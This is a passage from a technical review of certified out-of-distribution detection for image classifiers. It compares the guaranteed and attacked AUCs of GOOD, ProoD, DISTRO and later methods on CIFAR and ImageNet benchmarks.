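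On MNIST, GOOD₁₀₀ detected handwritten letters well but with almost no guarantee. It separated them from digits with an AUC of 99.0%, without having seen any letters in training. Its confidence on letters averaged 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for outlier exposure, and was highest on "i" and "l", which often look like a 1. At ε = 0.3, the guaranteed AUC was 3.3%, and the certified upper bound on confidence averaged 99.2% for letters. Attacks reduced the AUC only to 53.8%, so the true worst case lies between 3.3% and 53.8%.

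The radius may be part of the difficulty, since a change of 0.3 per pixel can noticeably fade a pen stroke and add grey strokes elsewhere. But the same network had a guaranteed AUC of 99.4% against greyscale CIFAR-10 photos at that radius, so the letters' resemblance to digits probably matters more.

### Certifying a network after training

GOOD needs a network trained to keep its IBP bounds low. In *Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) developed a bound for networks without such training, though it takes more computation. Their method treats each layer's output as a free variable and adds a penalty term for any mismatch between one layer's output and the next layer's input. The mismatch is zero for values the network can produce, so the maximum of this relaxed problem is never below the true maximum, whatever the penalty's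 weights. An optimiser can therefore search for the weights that give the lowest bound for each image.

They tested three CIFAR-10 networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and bounded the networks' average confidence over these random choices. At ε = 0.001, standard bound propagation gave a guaranteed AUC of 0 against CIFAR-100 for all three. The new method raised it to between 25.6% and 29.5%, while the AUC under attack was 60.9% to 67.4%. The calculation took about a minute and a half per image for the smallest network and seven minutes for the largest.

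GOOD₈₀'s 42.3% is higher and holds for a radius ten times as large. The networks differ too much for an exact comparison, but training for a simple bound seems to achieve more here than applying a better bound after training. Meinke and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They describe the verified networks as ACET models, whereas Berrada and colleagues report results for dropout networks, Bayesian networks and one MNIST network trained on outliers without attacks.

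### The cost in accuracy

Bitterwolf and colleagues say that their guarantees come without much loss in accuracy, which holds in comparison with a normally trained network of the same design. GOOD₁₀₀ and the normal network both classify 90.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and on SVHN GOOD₁₀₀ did slightly better, at 96.3% against 95.5%. Training for certified robustness on familiar images lowers accuracy far more. IBP training for that purpose had reached only 71.2% on CIFAR-10, at the slightly smaller radius of 2/255.

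The comparison leaves out the drawbacks of the design itself. Someone who does not need certificates can use a deeper network. Meinke and colleagues got 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a normally trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer architecture, with about half as many errors. GOOD cannot use such a network because its IBP bounds would be too loose. Although GOOD's CIFAR-10 network is shallow, it needs more memory than a ResNet50, which has 50 layers.

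GOOD failed when there were more classes. Meinke and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 with the original code and the CIFAR-10 settings, and its accuracy stayed below 25%, compared with 77.4% for a normally trained ResNet18. Settings chosen for CIFAR-100 might have worked better, but the number of logit differences grows with the square of the number of classes, from 100 on CIFAR-10 to 10,000 on CIFAR-100, and the penalty depends on the largest difference.

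## A certified detector joined to an ordinary classifier

GOOD lost accuracy because the network that classified the images also had to be simple enough for IBP. ProoD uses a small network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability p(i | x) that an image x is in-distribution, and a second network of any design to classify it. Meinke and colleagues certify only the discriminator.

As in CCU, the final probabilities are a weighted average of the classifier's softmax probabilities and 1/K, but the discriminator now supplies the weight, p(i | x), instead of Gaussian mixtures. Since a softmax probability can't exceed 1, the confidence in an ℓ∞-ball is at most

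1/K + (K − 1)/K · max p(i | u)

where u ranges over the ball. This holds even if an attack makes the classifier fully confident.

The discriminator has a single output g(x), with p(i | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). IBP gives an upper bound ḡ on g over the ball. ProoD needs only this bound, whereas GOOD needed one for every pair of classes. With ten classes and ḡ = −2, p(i | u) is at most 11.9% in the ball, so the confidence is at most 10% + 0.9 · 11.9% = 20.7%.

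### Training the two networks

The discriminator's loss is

average of log(1 + exp(−g(x))) + average of log(1 + exp(ḡ(z)))

where x is an in-distribution image and z an unrelated one. The loss is one-sided: it uses the worst case in the ball around z, but only the image itself for x. The network has five layers and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's. Larger discriminators did no better in a comparison of ten designs.

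Meinke and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure, applied to the combined probabilities. They call this semi-joint training. One can also attach a discriminator to a separately trained classifier, which avoids retraining the classifier but gives a weaker guarantee. In a test on animal photos, with flowers as the OOD images, the guaranteed AUC was 50.1% with separate training and 57.5% with semi-joint training.

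Between the two stages, they add a constant Δ to g. The discriminator's loss gives in-distribution and worst-case OOD images equal weight, as if each made up half of all inputs. This makes p(i | x) low even for many in-distribution images, which can hurt detection of unaltered OOD images. By Bayes' rule, adding Δ multiplies the assumed odds of an in-distribution input by e^Δ, so Δ = 3 changes them from 1:1 to about 20:1.

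The shift weakens the certificates. The following table continues the example with ḡ = −2 and adds a familiar photo with g = 1, for which the classifier's softmax probability is 90%.

| Δ | Confidence on the familiar photo | Confidence limit around the OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 88.6% | 75.8% |
| 6 | 89.9% | 98.4% |

At Δ = 6, the discriminator still ranks the two images correctly, but the certificate no longer guarantees that the familiar photo ranks higher. The discriminator now gives both images probabilities close to 1, so the guarantee depends mainly on the classifier's confidence. That confidence is below 1 for the familiar photo, but the certificate must cover the case where it is 1 for the OOD image. For the same reason, ProoD's guaranteed AUC can never exceed that of its discriminator.

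Meinke and colleagues trained a classifier for each whole-number value of Δ from 0 to 6. They chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC among those that beat outlier exposure on unaltered images from the training out-distribution. They kept Δ fixed during training because optimizing it would have raised it to increase confidence on familiar images until no guarantee was left.

### Why confidence falls far from the data

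ProoD also prevents asymptotic overconfidence, although both of its networks use ReLU. The discriminator's output has the form

g(x) = b − Σⱼ exp(tⱼ) · hⱼ(x)

where the hⱼ(x) are the outputs of the last hidden layer and training adjusts the numbers tⱼ. The final weights, −exp(tⱼ), are therefore always negative.

As in the ReLU theorem, βx eventually stays in one region as β grows, and the network is affine there. The last hidden layer then has the output βUx + d for some matrix U and vector d. No component of Ux can be negative, because the corresponding output would eventually fall below zero, and ReLU outputs are never negative. If Ux ≠ 0, at least one component is positive, and its output grows without limit. The final weight on that output is negative, so g goes to −∞ and p(i | βx), the weight on the classifier's prediction, approaches 0. Every class probability therefore approaches 1/K,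 even if the classifier's own confidence approaches 100%.

The condition Ux ≠ 0 excludes directions in which the last hidden layer stops changing. In such a direction g would stay constant, possibly at a high value. For example, if all the hidden outputs were zero, g would equal b, its maximum.

Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions by maximising g from 100 random starting points, first on a sphere of radius 100 and then on one of radius 1,000, with 20,000 steps on each. In all 100 directions they found, p(i | x) still fell to zero farther out, which suggests that exceptions are rare but does not rule them out. GOOD's confidence also stayed low far from the data in their tests because all the units in its last hidden layer were switched off there, but this is not guaranteed to happen in every direction.

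### Accuracy and certificates together

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn the collection over concerns about offensive labels. For the CIFAR experiments, Meinke and colleagues therefore used OpenImages, a large photo collection, as the training out-distribution. They also tested ProoD on Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photos of nine types of animals, and used the rest of ImageNet as outliers. The results at ε = 0.01 were:

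| In-distribution / OOD test images | Method | Accuracy | AUC | AAUC | GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 91.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| | GOOD₈₀, retrained | 87.39% | 76.7% | 57.1% | 47.1% |
| | ProoD, Δ = 3 | 94.99% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 77.25% | 77.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| | ProoD, Δ = 5 | 77.16% | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
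| Restricted ImageNet / Flowers | Outlier exposure | 97.10% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| | ProoD, Δ = 4 | 97.25% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

ProoD almost matches GOOD's guarantee on CIFAR-10 and has far higher accuracy. The discriminator would not be enough on its own, since its AUC on unaltered CIFAR-100 photos was only 62.9%. The classifier has low confidence on most unaltered OOD images, and the discriminator limits how far an attack can raise that confidence.

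On CIFAR-100 the guarantee is weak. The discriminator alone had a guaranteed AUC of 52.1%, so most of the drop comes from combining it with the classifier. A classifier with 100 classes and 77% accuracy probably has low confidence on many familiar images, and the large Δ makes that low confidence reduce the guaranteed AUC more.

The guaranteed and adversarial AUCs differ by at most 1.4 percentage points on the main test sets, so a better attack or a tighter proof could change either figure only slightly. Uniform noise is an exception. For CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUC on uniform noise was 35.0%, but attacks reduced the AUC only to 94.7%.

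Replacing the tiny images as training outliers made it harder to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. With the tiny images, ProoD had an AUC of 96.0% and outlier exposure had 96.1%. The tiny images may have worked so well because CIFAR-100 comes from the same collection. ProoD's guarantee was slightly lower with them, at 41.9%.

The certificates also extend to larger changes than those used in training. At ε = 8/255, about three times the training radius, the guaranteed AUC was still 39.2% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and 42.8% for Restricted ImageNet against Flowers.

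### Re-testing ATOM and ACET

The case for certificates depends partly on how far one can trust attacks. Meinke and colleagues re-tested several published networks, including the CIFAR-100 ACET network, which collapsed, and ATOM, which selects its training outliers from a large pool. Using several gradient-based attacks from varied starting points and a gradient-free search, they reduced ATOM's AUC from 93.7% to 14.4% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 64.3% to 0.2% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Only the CIFAR-10 ACET network held up, with an AUC of 80.5%.

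Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET and ATOM with OpenImages for their main comparison. Attacks reduced the AUCs of these models to 4.0% and 21.7% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, well below ProoD's guarantee of 46.1%. They say that retraining did not cause the low scores because the original models perform even worse, but results in their own appendix contradict this for the original CIFAR-10 ACET network. That network has an accuracy of 91.5% and may well be more robust than ProoD, but this is unknown because 80.5% is only an upper bound on its worst-case AUC.

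Retraining gave inconsistent results for both methods. One ATOM network for CIFAR-100 kept an AUC of 50.3% under attack, compared with 17.4% for ProoD, but its accuracy was only 68.3%.

### How free the guarantees are

The title of the ProoD paper describes the guarantees as "(almost) for free", which is fair for accuracy and for the detection of unaltered images. Over five CIFAR-10 training runs with the tiny images, Meinke and colleagues found no significant difference between ProoD and outlier exposure on either measure.

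The guarantees are less useful than the AUCs suggest, because deploying a detector requires choosing a threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ProoD wrongly accepts 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 photos, slightly fewer than outlier exposure. The guaranteed upper bound on that rate under attack is 99.9%, and attacks reached 99.7%. The bound was 100% on every other main test set. The threshold has to be low enough to accept in-distribution images the network is unsure about, and an attacker can raise the score of almost any OOD image above it. ProoD's certificates therefore help only at stricter thresholds, which reject more in-distribution images.

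Meinke and colleagues write that no current method can give useful bounds on this rate. Their discriminator alone did somewhat better, with a guaranteed rate of 65.2% on the flowers, but it also wrongly accepted far more unaltered flowers than ProoD did (59.2% against 18.5%).

An existing classifier trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 images has no certificate, but attacks on CIFAR-100 photos reduced its AUC only from 82.7% to 75.3%. ProoD's worst-case AUC on the same task can't be higher than 46.8%. The robust classifier's accuracy is 87.35%, so it makes about two and a half times as many errors as ProoD. Attaching ProoD's discriminator to it left its predictions unchanged and added a guaranteed AUC of only 14.3%. Someone who can accept the lower accuracy probably gets much more robustness from such a classifier than from ProoD, though most of it is unproven.

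The method also adds training time. On CIFAR, the discriminator took about 16 hours to train on one graphics card, and each of the seven classifiers used to choose Δ took more than four hours. Once trained, the discriminator adds less than a third to the classifier's memory use.

### DISTRO and smoothing certificates

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) extends ProoD. Its method, DISTRO, adds noise to each image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images), and passes the result to ProoD's classifier. The discriminator still receives the original image.

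Averaged over several OOD test sets for CIFAR-10, the AUC under attack rose from 64.2% with ProoD to 83.2% with DISTRO, while accuracy stayed at 95.5%. DISTRO also protects familiar images. When attackers could change each pixel by 2/255, accuracy was 73.3% with DISTRO and 2.7% with ProoD. But the guaranteed AUC for ℓ∞-balls remained at 59.5%, because it depends on the discriminator, which is the same in both methods. The gain in AUC under attack may be partly an artefact, since the random noise makes gradients less reliable for the attacker. When Franco and colleagues retrained both methods with the same architecture and outliers, the gain shrank to seven percentage points.

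They also introduced certificates for ℓ2-balls, which limit the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. These use randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of an image. If the largest averaged probability p exceeds 1/2, their theorem limits the confidence to

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 60% the limit is 80%, but for any p above about 66% it exceeds 100% and is useless.

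By this measure, the guaranteed AUC rose from 52.4% for ProoD to 89.0% for DISTRO. Unlike ProoD's ℓ∞ figures, these do not bound the worst case, because Franco and colleagues gave a score of 0 to every image with p ≤ 1/2, which the theorem does not cover. An OOD image with p = 30% therefore counts as safely detected, although the theorem does not limit the confidence around it. Their proof also bounds how fast the averaged output changes, and this bound holds for every p, so it could supply a limit. But at σ = 0.12, the value they used, that limit would exceed 100% for any ball large enough to contain the ℓ∞-ball of radius 0.01.

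Another result can't be right. In the comparison with equal architectures, ATOM is reported to have a guaranteed AUC of 97.6% for ℓ∞-balls, but attacks in balls of the same radius reduced its AUC to 62.8%.

### Certified detection since 2025

IBP is still at the core of all recent leading methods for certified training, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Recent work on detection, though, has mostly pursued guarantees other than a limit on confidence around each OOD image.

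In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) model how far familiar images usually lie from their neighbours in a network's internal representation, and reject images that lie unusually far away. They prove that, with a chosen probability, the classifier rejects an altered training image unless the change exceeds a certain threshold. The proof requires a limit on how fast the representation can change with the image, and Atienza and colleagues ask whether the threshold is always above zero. The theorem does not cover an altered chimpanzee photo, because the original was not a training image.

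A detector can also meet its guarantee while failing to detect outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies a limit on false alarms for a detector that keeps learning from its inputs, some of which an attacker controls. The limit held in every test, but when the attacker moved outliers three quarters of the way toward familiar examples, the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

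Certified detectors for other kinds of data come closer to ProoD's aim. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a certified AUC of 98.2% for defects in one set of industrial images, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.2. It uses randomized smoothing and notes that too much noise would hide the defects. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) reports that certification lowered the average AUC from 90.8% to 85.1%.

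The nearest recent comparison on CIFAR-10 is with ROSS, a method that has no certificate. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) present it in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. ROSS computes a detection score on 25 noisy copies of an image and combines the median with a measure of how much the scores vary. It works with an already trained classifier and needs no outliers. At ε = 8/255, attacks on OOD images reduced the average AUC of ordinary confidence to 3.8%, while the best version of ROSS kept 58.8%.

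Stoica and colleagues did not test ProoD. At the same radius, ProoD's guaranteed AUC was between 30.4% and 50.2% on its four main test sets, which only partly overlap with those used for ROSS. ROSS may be more robust than ProoD, but its main tests attacked the underlying score instead of ROSS itself. A direct attack at half the radius was weaker, which is somewhat reassuring, though ROSS's true worst-case AUC could still be below ProoD's guarantee.
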